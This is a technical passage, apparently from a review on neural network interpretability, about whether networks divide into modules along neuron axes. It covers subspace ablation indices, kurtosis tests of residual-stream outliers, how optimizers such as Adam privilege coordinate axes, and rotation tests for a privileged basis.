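Saha and colleagues avoid having to interpret the axes by choosing the functions first. Let h be a layer's activations and Q a square matrix. They train Q so that the transformed vector splits into three blocks,

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res),

where z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and z_res holds everything else. They do this separately for the three nested families of permutations, rotations and invertible maps, and the most restricted family that succeeds indicates how the network arranges the two functions. If a permutation is enough, each function has its own neurons.

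For networks trained on explicit tasks, they add a linear readout to each of the first two blocks and train Q and the readouts together, so that the answers to task A can be read from z_A and those to task B from z_B. The readouts could succeed even if the network itself does not use the blocks, so they test whether it does by ablation. At every time step they compute z, set one block to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue.

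A double dissociation means that removing A's block harms only task A and removing B's block harms only task B. Let s_A and s_B be the losses of accuracy on each task when its own block goes, and c_A and c_B the losses when the other block goes. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0).

It compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects, so one strong intended effect cannot hide the absence of the other.

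They tested this on recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned eleven tasks used in neuroscience. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks have no computation in common. Some networks used a tanh nonlinearity and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that seems to encourage units to specialize.

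| Change of axes | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| None: assign units by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Permutation found by training | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that guessed would be right one time in five. The intact networks are more than 95% accurate, so reducing one to guessing by ablation would give an index of at most about 0.8. The softplus networks come close to this in a rotated basis and get most of the way there in the basis of their own units. In the tanh networks, removing units harms both tasks, but removing subspaces partly separates them. Yang and colleagues, who devised these tasks, had concluded from the units that tanh networks lack modular structure.

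The softplus score is lower for invertible maps than for rotations, although every rotation is an invertible map. Training must therefore have failed to find the best invertible map, and the indices are lower bounds on the highest value possible in each family.

### When a rotation is not enough

A second experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy signals about motion and colour and must report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Units and rotations gave an index near zero for blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions, while invertible maps gave about 0.28 with 15 dimensions per block. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on each task was 0.872 before ablation. Removing the motion block lowered it to 0.508 on motion and 0.836 on colour, and removing the colour block lowered it to 0.846 on motion and 0.558 on colour. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing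 between two answers gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

An invertible map can separate functions that a rotation cannot, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the state is h = (h1, h2), function A depends only on h1, and function B depends only on h1 + h2. Setting h1 to zero disables A but also changes h1 + h2. An orthogonal projection that removes one direction disables A completely only if that direction is (1, 0), and leaves B untouched only if it is at right angles to (1, 1). No direction meets both conditions, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart.

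The invertible map z = (h1, h1 + h2) avoids this difficulty. Setting z_A to zero and converting back gives the state (0, h1 + h2), which disables A and leaves B unchanged. Setting z_B to zero gives (h1, −h1), which disables B and leaves A unchanged. This works because a general invertible map can use one direction to measure a quantity and another to remove it, while a rotation must use the same direction for both.

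### Vision and language models

Pretrained models do not come with two separate tasks, so for them Saha and colleagues trained Q on matched examples. For images, function A is content and function B is style. They redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles and trained Q so that two versions of the same photograph lie close together in the content block and two photographs in the same style lie close together in the style block.

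The test set has 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so each image has 99 companions with the same content and 99 with the same style. Style selectivity is the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block that have its style, divided by the same share in the content block. Content selectivity is the reverse, and 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the results were:

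| Change of axes | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Most of the other architectures showed the same ordering. The exception was the ResNet family of convolutional networks, where even invertible maps gave a style selectivity of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

For language, the two functions are meaning and syntax. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax block was more accurate than the meaning block at finding sentences with the same grammatical form. The difference, as a fraction of the syntax block's accuracy, was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with an invertible map. The meaning block's corresponding advantage in finding paraphrases was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, so the invertible map did not improve on the rotation there. Saha and colleagues label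 these results "Pythia 410M" in the caption but attribute them to GPT-2 XL in the text. A fuller table in their appendix, which lists the two models separately, matches the caption.

Retrieval is a weaker test than ablation because it measures what a block contains, not whether the network uses it. In the motion and colour experiment, for example, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted each signal. The two directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block from a vision model and checking whether the model can still recognize textures but not objects.

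Retrieval also depends on distances within a block, which an invertible map can change. The map can shrink the directions in the style block that carry content information until they no longer affect which images are nearest, even though the information is still there. Some of the rise from 7.23 to 16.08 may therefore come from reweighting directions within the blocks rather than separating the blocks more cleanly.

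### Can a flexible map manufacture modules?

A successful search is weaker evidence of modularity when the search has more freedom. If it can use any invertible matrix Q, success is guaranteed under a simple condition. Suppose task A depends on a state h only through the numbers a_1·h, …, a_p·h, and task B only through b_1·h, …, b_q·h. If all of these vectors are linearly independent, Q can have the a vectors as its first p rows, the b vectors as its next q rows, and other rows that complete the matrix. Setting the first p coordinates of Qh to zero then sets all of A's numbers to zero and changes none of B's.

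Up to 256 randomly chosen vectors in a 256-dimensional space are almost certain to be linearly independent. An invertible map could therefore almost certainly separate two functions that each depend on the state through 15 unrelated numbers. Perfect separation is harder in a recurrent network, because the edited state also feeds into the next step, and a limit on how much the map can stretch the space rules out nearly parallel vectors. Still, a double dissociation under an invertible map mainly shows that the two functions do not rely on the same directions. This is a real property of the network, but a weaker one than having few connections between two groups.

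In one control, Saha and colleagues drew 100 random maps for each of the ten motion and colour networks. These had the same singular values as the trained map, so they stretched space equally unevenly but in different directions. The average index was 0.261 for the trained maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. In another control, they retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave 0.010. These results rule out uneven stretching alone, or an optimizer that can find modules in noise, as the cause of the high index. But shuffled answers contain nothing for the readouts to learn, so a map trained on them would not be expected to find directions that the network uses.

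Tasks that should not separate are a harder test, because the search then has real answers to learn from. DlyDM1 is DM1 with a delay between the stimuli, so it includes all of DM1's computation and adds memory. CtxDM1 uses the same comparison as DM1 but requires the network to ignore some of the input. The table gives the highest index that any invertible map achieved across all the block sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

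| Pair of tasks | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 (nothing in common) | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 (one includes the other) | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 (common core) | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The search therefore fails when the tasks share their main computation, even with the most favourable settings. This is good evidence that it does not separate every set of tasks it is given.

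The vision controls support the same conclusion. With shuffled labels, selectivity on Swin-Base stayed close to 1 for all three families. Saha and colleagues also took images of ten digits in 100 styles and tried to separate an image's content from the digit it shows, which should be impossible because the content determines the digit. The content block was still good at finding images with the same content, but the digit block was no better than the content block at finding images with the same digit. Its advantage score was −0.08, whereas the style block had scored 0.57.

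A further check with different block sizes was less reassuring. Some of the maps for the vision model stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Most maps were far less extreme, and the separation also appeared with much milder ones, so it does not depend on such stretching. But a map that uneven is close to losing a direction altogether, which a bound on stretching should prevent.

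### What the search leaves out

The method of Saha and colleagues can only find functions that someone has named and can illustrate with examples, and it handles them two at a time. The experiments cover three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks, and a task's subspace in one pair need not match its subspace in another. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to more than two functions.

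In the motion and colour networks, removing the third block, z_res, lowered accuracy on both tasks from 0.87 to about 0.72, so both depend on something that neither named block contains. The double-dissociation index can therefore be high even when two functions share a good deal of machinery. It also applies only to one pair of functions in one layer's activations, not to a division of the whole network. The Local Interaction Basis covers every layer and does not require named functions, but it revealed no modules when tried on language models.

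## What makes a basis privileged, and how can one test for it?

The searches of Bushnaq and colleagues and of Saha and colleagues are needed because a network's own neurons may be the wrong units. There is less reason to search if the neuron axes are already special. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions. Basis alignment means that the network's features or functions also lie along those axes. Privilege makes alignment possible but does not guarantee it. A tanh layer is not rotationally symmetric, so its neuron axes are privileged, yet removing units from the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues did not separate the two tasks at all.

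All known sources of privilege involve an operation that acts on each coordinate separately. This operation can be part of the network, the optimizer, the noise added during training, or a constraint on the activations.

### Activation functions

The state of a network can be described by its single neurons or by patterns across many of them. Smolensky's chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) discusses this "neural and conceptual interpretation" of such models. In a linear layer, the two descriptions are interchangeable because one can choose the axes freely. An elementwise nonlinearity restricts the changes of basis to permutations and, for some functions, scalings or sign flips.

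The special axes need not be the ones in which a program stores the numbers. If R is a rotation and σ acts on each entry, the function f(x) = Rσ(Rᵀx) singles out the columns of R. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, argues from this that neurons are a product of the activation function's symmetry, and proposes functions with no special axes at all:

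f(x) = σ(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Bird's function f changes only the length of the activation vector, and a rotation R changes only its direction. So f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every R, and the next weight matrix can undo any rotation. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. With σ = tanh, Bird's function gives both a length of 1.00. Elementwise tanh gives them lengths of 1.41 and 1.00, so it treats the two directions differently.

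In such a network, as in deep linear networks, the singular value decomposition can turn the connections between two hidden layers into separate chains without changing the function the network computes. With Bird's functions, one can do this for every other matrix, which removes almost half of the parameters of a deep, wide network. By Bird's formula, a network with five weight matrices of width 256 keeps about 60% of its parameters.

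A low n-cut between two such layers would again be no evidence about the function. It would also be misleading about the chains, which still interact because f multiplies every coordinate by σ(‖x‖)/‖x‖, a factor that depends on all the coordinates. A neuron graph omits this factor because it is not a weight.

### The kurtosis test for the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because transformers apply no elementwise nonlinearity directly to the residual stream, so its coordinates should have no special role. A large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

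In 2023, Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This threshold is arbitrary, so they also looked for a measure that doesn't need one.

They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d entries x_i of one token's activation vector, with mean m, it is

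kurtosis = average of (x_i − m)⁴ / [average of (x_i − m)²]².

Entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of 3. The argument that an unprivileged stream should also give 3 has three steps:

1. If no basis is special, each feature points in a random direction.
2. One can draw a random direction by filling a vector with independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling it, because a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation. The entries of a single feature's vector therefore look like Gaussian samples.
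3. The activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors, and sums of independent Gaussian numbers are Gaussian.

(For a random direction in d dimensions, the exact expected value, with m taken as zero, is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 for d = 1,280.)

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. If 1,279 entries are standard Gaussian and one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. After a random rotation, that one entry contributes about 0.56 in magnitude to each coordinate, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

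Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3 across the layers. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the values were almost exactly 3. So the heavy tails depend on the choice of basis.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, because the features' own activations could be Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues think Gaussian activations are unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning zero on most inputs.

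The test also does not show what the special coordinates do. A few coordinates with extreme values are enough to raise the kurtosis, even if every other feature points in an arbitrary direction.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm depends slightly on the basis because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain, so Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed as well as before, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

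A second possible cause was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so training might favour putting large and small features in different coordinates. Rotating the trained model had almost no effect on its loss (see the section on rotating the stream), so the finished model does not rely on such an arrangement. To check whether rounding matters during training, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

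In the shared-rotation model, every read from the stream applies the same rotation and every write applies its inverse, so the stream uses one basis while the layers compute in another. The rotations cancel, which makes this model mathematically the same as the ordinary one, and any difference would have to come from rounding. In the independent-rotations model, each read and write has its own rotation, so no two layers share axes.

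Both models trained as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the shared-rotation model, the activations regained their heavy tails once the model rotated them back into the layers' basis. In the independent-rotations model, the tails inside the layers were small and mostly in early layers. The alignment therefore comes from the layers' computation, not from how the stream stores information, and it becomes strong only when many layers use the same axes.

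These results make rounding an unlikely cause. The strongest remaining basis-dependent operation that Elhage and colleagues knew of was the Adam optimizer. They did not test it, and acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

### Why Adam prefers some axes

The direction of an Adam step depends on the coordinates, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, estimated from a running average of the squared gradient. Suppose a loss with two weights has the gradient (3, 4). Gradient descent steps along this gradient however we rotate the axes. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step goes along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates.

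Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such dependence. Let f be the loss and g(w) = f(Rᵀw) the same loss in rotated coordinates. The gradient of g at Rw is R∇f(w), so a step of size η goes from Rw to

Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the rotated version of the ordinary step. By induction the entire run is rotated. The same holds for SGD with momentum.

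This explains why SGD should leave the residual stream without a privileged basis. Independent Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every rotation. If rotating the weights also leaves the network's function unchanged and rotates the optimizer's updates in the same way, every rotated version of the final network is equally likely, so no axis is systematically favored. A single run could still end with its features along the axes by chance, but this is unlikely. Learned gains for individual coordinates are an exception even under SGD, because they act on each coordinate separately.

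An experiment supports this. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, reaches an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100, while the same model trained to the same loss by SGD with momentum stays near 0 throughout. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model. The experiment is hard to repeat at a larger scale because SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach that loss.

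Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam benefits from the usual axes. At every step they computed the gradients as usual, rotated them, let Adam choose an update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated that update back. They varied which weights the rotation mixed:

| Scope of the rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those entering the same neuron | No significant slowdown |
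| Input-wise | Those leaving the same neuron | Slower in the transformers |
| Layer-wise | All those in one layer | Slower still |
| Global | All those in the network | GPT-2 16% slower, a small vision transformer 96% slower |

A ResNet-50 image classifier lost very little under any of these rotations. The transformers' slowdown means that Adam exploits information in the usual axes. After training GPT-2 under a global rotation, Maes and colleagues found that Adam's running averages of squared gradients were more alike across weights, so Adam had less variation to adapt to.

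The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues, which trained normally, does not contradict this because its rotations mixed residual stream coordinates but never the weights of different MLP neurons.

Adam trained GPT-2 faster than in the standard basis when Maes and colleagues rotated the weights into new axes every 200 steps, taking the axes from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient matrix. They measured training speed, not whether the features aligned with the new axes. But if Adam pulls features toward the axes in which it works, changing those axes should change the directions the features align with.

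### Newer optimizers

Muon, an optimizer that has spread quickly in language-model training, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average M of the matrix's gradients, writes it as M = USVᵀ, and steps along UVᵀ, which amounts to setting every singular value to 1. Rotating the rows and columns of M to get QMPᵀ changes the step to QUVᵀPᵀ, which is the same step in rotated coordinates. *Muon-C* (2026), which adapts the optimizer to convolutional networks, states this property as a theorem.

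A transformer trained entirely with Muon should have no privileged basis in its residual stream, by the same argument as for SGD. But training recipes commonly keep Adam for the embeddings and the output head, which write to the stream and read from it directly, so some alignment with the coordinate axes could remain.

Measuring the stream's kurtosis in a model pretrained with Muon would settle this, but nobody seems to have done so. The closest evidence comes from work on storing models at lower precision. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose features already have their directions, so one would expect a small difference even if Muon does not align features with the axes.

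*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares transformers trained from scratch with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with KL Shampoo, which also works on whole matrices. With AdamW, the excess kurtosis reached 73,998 in an early layer and 553 in a late one. With KL Shampoo, the activations of ordinary transformers also became non-Gaussian, but more gradually.

That seems to conflict with the theory, but these numbers cannot come from the test of Elhage and colleagues. The kurtosis of d numbers is never larger than d, so a value of 73,998 would require a stream with at least that many coordinates. The figure must pool the activations of many tokens. Pooled kurtosis also rises when some tokens have much longer vectors than others, an effect that does not depend on the basis. Recomputing the kurtosis after a random rotation would separate this effect from that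 of a privileged basis.

### Do different training runs share axes?

If every feature lay along an axis, two training runs that learned the same features would differ mainly in the order of the stream's coordinates, and perhaps in some of their signs. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 stream coordinates, trained from different random seeds.

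For each pair of models, he ran the same text through both and collected the activations at one place in the stream as two matrices, A and B. He then found the orthogonal matrix R that makes AR as close as possible to B. To see whether R was close to leaving the axes in place, he measured the size of R − I. For any orthogonal matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. That sum is close to 0 for a random rotation, so the expected distance is √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The average over 56 combinations of model pair and position was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R were also statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations.

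The distance from R to the nearest permutation was 29.6, a little less than 32, but a random rotation would give about the same distance. The entries of a random rotation are about 1/√512 = 0.044 in size, and the largest in each row is about three times that, so a permutation that picks out large entries is always somewhat closer than the identity. The coordinates of one model therefore do not correspond to those of another, even after reordering.

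This is evidence against strong alignment in the stream as a whole. It is consistent with the findings about outliers, because two or three coordinates matching between seeds would not change any of these statistics much.

McCann also concludes, on weaker evidence, that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. The randomness of R does not show this, because finding the best R always returns an orthogonal matrix, and the one found for two unrelated sets of activations would also look random. His main support comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few feature directions at a time. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model did worse than a constant guess on another model's activations in most layers, but after rotation it explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

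But in a smaller model that he also studied, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of pure Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions of high variance. A stricter test is whether the same feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between firing patterns was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. So a rotation accounts for part of the difference between the seeds, but much of the difference remains.

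In a 2026 post, Guda uses the word "privileged" in another sense. He sets aside the output head's vector for the token that a model predicts, then sorts the remaining directions in the residual stream by how much activations vary along them. Scrambling the few directions with the most variance changed the generated text after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 tokens for random directions.

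The direction Guda starts from changes with each prediction, and rotating the weights rotates it along with the stream, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. He finds it striking that the predicted token's vector lies at 84° to 87° from the directions of greatest variance. But in streams with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would typically be about 89° from any given one, so the predicted token's vector is closer to those directions than expected by chance.

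### When do functions line up with neurons?

An activation function or an optimizer can make the axes privileged without giving each neuron one function. Theories of neuron alignment are attempts to predict when that happens.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, study a layer that must encode several variables, which they call sources, under two constraints from biology. Activations cannot be negative, and the network should use as little energy as possible. They measure energy as squared activations plus a penalty on squared weights. Rotating the layer changes neither term, so the non-negativity constraint alone makes the neuron axes privileged.

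The case of two sources shows how it works. Let s1 and s2 have mean zero and be uncorrelated. One neuron can encode both as

z = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + b,

or two neurons can encode one each, with biases b1 and b2. Each bias must be just large enough to keep its neuron from going negative. The average squared activation of the mixed neuron is

w1²⟨s1²⟩ + w2²⟨s2²⟩ + b²,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the data. The two separate neurons have the same first two terms, with b1² + b2² in place of b². Mixing saves energy exactly when b² < b1² + b2².

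Suppose both weights are 1 and each source ranges from −1 to 1, so b1 = b2 = 1. If both sources can reach −1 at the same time, the mixed neuron needs b = 2. Separate neurons are then more efficient, because b² = 4 is more than b1² + b2² = 2. If the data satisfy |s1| + |s2| ≤ 1, the sum never falls below −1, so b = 1 is enough and the mixed neuron is more efficient. The sources are uncorrelated in both cases, so the difference comes from which combinations of extreme values occur.

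Dorrell and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for linear autoencoders, networks that encode the sources and decode them again with linear maps. In the best solution, each neuron encodes at most one source if and only if the data points surround a certain ellipse computed from the sources' minimum values and correlations. Data that include every combination of the sources' extreme values meet this condition. Whether the condition holds doesn't depend on how heavily the energy cost counts the weights, but deleting a single data point can break it.

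They also trained nonlinear networks, for which they have no proof. In one task, an image has a single bright pixel, and the network reports which region the pixel is in and where it lies within that region. With ReLU units and energy penalties, separate neurons handled the two answers, but without these constraints the answers were mixed. Removing the corner combinations of the two answers from the training data mixed them again. Making the answers correlated while keeping the corners did much less harm.

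In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. During training they added random noise to every neuron, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α = 0, the noise had the same variance for all neurons and the weights stayed mixed. With α = 1 or α = 2, the weights separated into four groups. They found the groups by comparing neurons' incoming weight vectors after scaling each to unit length, so rescaling could not have produced the result.

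For one hidden layer, they derive the extra squared error that the noise causes:

extra error = σ² Σ_j |h_j|^α · (sum of neuron j's squared outgoing weights),

where σ sets the noise strength. For α = 0 this is an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. It stays the same when one rotates the hidden layer, so it cannot favour separate neurons over mixtures. For α above 0, the cost depends on each neuron's own activation.

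That alone is still not enough. A linear network trained on four identity functions with α = 2 stayed mixed. With independent inputs of equal variance, the average penalty on a neuron in a linear network is the squared length of its incoming weight vector times the squared length of its outgoing weight vector. If the hidden layer is a rotated copy of the inputs, both lengths are 1 for every neuron whatever the rotation, so mixing does not increase the penalty.

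The type of nonlinearity matters too. Qian and colleagues report that ReLU encourages separation because, unlike tanh and sigmoid, it does not level off for large inputs. This fits the difference Saha and colleagues found between softplus and tanh networks.

Dropout may also privilege the neuron basis, because it multiplies each activation by zero or a constant and so adds noise with variance proportional to the squared activation, as with α = 2. This could help explain the low n-cuts of networks trained with dropout, which Lange and colleagues attributed to near-identical neurons. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using the n-cut alone.

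In small networks, stronger noise gave clearer groups but a higher test error. Separation also requires training data that cover the combinations of inputs, and the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of separate functions.

### The rotation test

One cannot tell from any of these theories whether the neurons of a particular trained network are special, but one can test this by comparing a score in the network's own basis with the same score in random bases.

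*Network Dissection* (2017) contains an early test for a privileged basis. It counts how many distinct visual concepts, such as objects or textures, match the activity of single units in an image classifier, to test whether the units are meaningful or whether any direction in activation space would match as many concepts. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), assumes by default that any direction would do as well, because an earlier study had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them.

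Researchers multiplied the activations f(x) in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognize scenes, by a random orthogonal matrix Q. The rest of the network, g, can undo this by computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated activations r, so the outputs stay the same. The rotated activations matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The experiment also tested partial rotations, and the longer version of the paper reports that rotation significantly reduced the count in a second network too. Rotation preserves the information in the layer, so the concepts must lie along its original axes more often than along random directions.

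The kurtosis test has the same form, with kurtosis as the score and 3 as the known value for random bases. A modularity score has no such known value, so one has to generate the comparison:

1. Compute the score of the network as it stands, including the search for groups.
2. Draw a random rotation R. A standard way is to fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and make its columns orthogonal.
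3. Multiply every matrix that writes to the space by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right.
4. Search for groups again with the same settings and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and see where the original score ranks. With 99 rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

In the residual stream, step 3 is a reparameterization if the network uses RMSNorm and its gains are folded into the reading matrices. In a ReLU layer it is not one, but the test still works if one treats the rotated graph as describing a network with the activation function Rσ(Rᵀx).

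The comparison with shuffled weights, which Filan and colleagues use, answers a different question.

| | Shuffling weights | Rotating the basis |
|---|---|---|
| The network's function | Destroyed | Kept |
| The set of weight values | Kept | Changed |
| The matrices' singular values | Changed | Kept |
| What a good original score shows | The arrangement of the weights matters, given their sizes | The axes matter, given the function |

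A network's axes can be special by the rotation test even when the network is ordinary by the shuffle test, as in the two-chain example with a two-coordinate stream. Its writing and reading matrices are both the identity, and its n-cut is 0. After a random rotation, the n-cut averages 0.56, and only rotations that swap or flip the coordinates bring it back to 0. For the shuffle test, each matrix has two ones and two zeros, which can be arranged in 6 ways, so there are 36 shuffled networks. If we drop unconnected nodes, 14 of them also split into two separate pieces and have an n-cut of 0.

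A graph of virtual weights has the same score however the residual stream is rotated, so the rotation test cannot find anything. But shuffling may still show that the connections between neurons have structure.

Several things besides modules can make a network pass the rotation test. Rotation makes zero weights nonzero, so a heavily pruned network will usually have a lower n-cut than its rotations, however its remaining weights are arranged. A few outlier coordinates of the kind Adam produces can also distinguish the original basis from rotated ones. One can check for this by repeating the test with those coordinates fixed and rotating only the rest.

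The p-value should be reported with an effect size. In a stream with hundreds of coordinates, random rotations are likely to have nearly identical scores, so even a tiny advantage for the original basis would be statistically significant. The network's own basis can also score better than random bases without being the best one. In the softplus networks of Saha and colleagues, a trained rotation separated the tasks better than the units did.

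## When does a privileged basis justify dividing a network by neurons?

A rotation test can show that a network's neuron axes differ from random ones, but not that its neurons fall into groups with separate jobs. Arguments for dividing a network by neurons often run together three claims:

- The axes are special: the architecture or the training treats them differently from other directions.
- The features lie along the axes, so that each neuron responds to one thing.
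- The computations divide along the axes, so that one group of neurons does one job and another group does another.

Splitting neurons into modules makes sense only if the network's computations divide along the neuron axes. Neither a privileged basis nor features aligned with those axes guarantees this.

### Three tasks through two neurons

Take three inputs f1, f2 and f3, each 0 or 1, with at most one of them active at a time. A network has to copy each input to its own output, so the three tasks have nothing to do with each other. Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough:

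h1 = ReLU(f1 + f3), h2 = ReLU(f2 + f3)

y1 = ReLU(h1 − h2), y2 = ReLU(h2 − h1), y3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

| Active input | h1, h2 | y1, y2, y3 | y1, y2, y3 with h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| f1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| f2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| f3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The outputs are exactly right in every case. The ReLUs make the hidden axes privileged, but the layer represents three features in two dimensions (superposition), and each neuron responds to two unrelated inputs.

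Every output has weights of size 1 from both neurons, so the neurons cannot be divided among the tasks. Removing h1 stops y1 and y3 from firing and makes y2 fire falsely when f3 is active. Setting h1 to its average, which is 1/2 if the four cases in the table are equally common, causes errors in all three outputs. In the neuron graph, the best split into two groups has an n-cut of 0.8, which six different splits achieve, while a split that ignores the edges would score about 1.

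This arrangement works only because the inputs are sparse. If f1 and f2 were active together, the hidden state would be (1, 1), the same as for f3, and only y3 would fire.

The layer divides along axes other than its neurons. Let u = h1 − h2 and v = h1 + h2, which are the hidden coordinates after a 45-degree rotation, up to scale. Then y1 = ReLU(u), y2 = ReLU(−u) and y3 = ReLU(v − 1). Setting u to zero makes y1 and y2 zero but leaves y3 correct, and setting v to zero makes y3 zero but leaves y1 and y2 correct. There are three tasks and only two axes, so y1 and y2 share u, with y1 using its positive values and y2 its negative values.

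On the allowed inputs, h1 and h2 receive only sums of non-negative numbers, so the hidden ReLUs leave these sums unchanged and the layer behaves like a linear one. The ReLUs make the neuron axes a privileged basis, but this doesn't affect what the layer computes on these inputs.

Even when features align with neurons, the network may not divide by neurons. Suppose two neurons compute h1 = ReLU(f1) and h2 = ReLU(f2) from features f1 and f2, and the outputs are h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. Each neuron responds to one feature, but removing either neuron damages both outputs. Similarly, in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, 30% of the units specialized in one of the two tasks, as measured by the variance of their activity, but removing units did not separate the tasks.

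A network's computations can also be divided by neurons when its features are not aligned with individual neurons. The neurons in one group may mix that group's features in any way, as long as they don't represent the features of other groups. This condition is weaker than requiring each neuron to represent a single feature.

### Four conditions

A partition of a network's units into modules is justified if it meets four conditions:

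1. A nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Otherwise one can rotate the units without changing the function, and the groups belong to an arbitrary choice of axes.
2. The function fixes the scale of each unit, or the method ignores scale. Otherwise rescaling can move a neuron from one group to another.
3. The network's own axes score better than random rotations of them.
4. Removing a group harms its own function much more than removing a random group of the same size does, and mostly spares the other functions.

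The architecture is enough to answer the questions of nonlinearity and scale, but testing for alignment and selective damage requires experiments on the trained network. The two-neuron network above has the right kind of nonlinearity, and one can fix its scales by convention, but it fails the ablation test.

### Why a good score is not enough

The ablation test is necessary because a weight graph can become more modular while the computation stays just as entangled. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared a vision transformer with pruned versions of itself. It measured modularity as the gap between the n-cut of each MLP's graph and the average n-cut of shuffled copies. The gap was 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after removing 90%.

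Zhang then looked for class circuits, the smallest sets of nodes that still reproduce the model's decisions about one class when every other node is set to its average activation. In the dense model, these circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. In the pruned models, they were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and the circuits for different classes overlapped no less than in the dense model.

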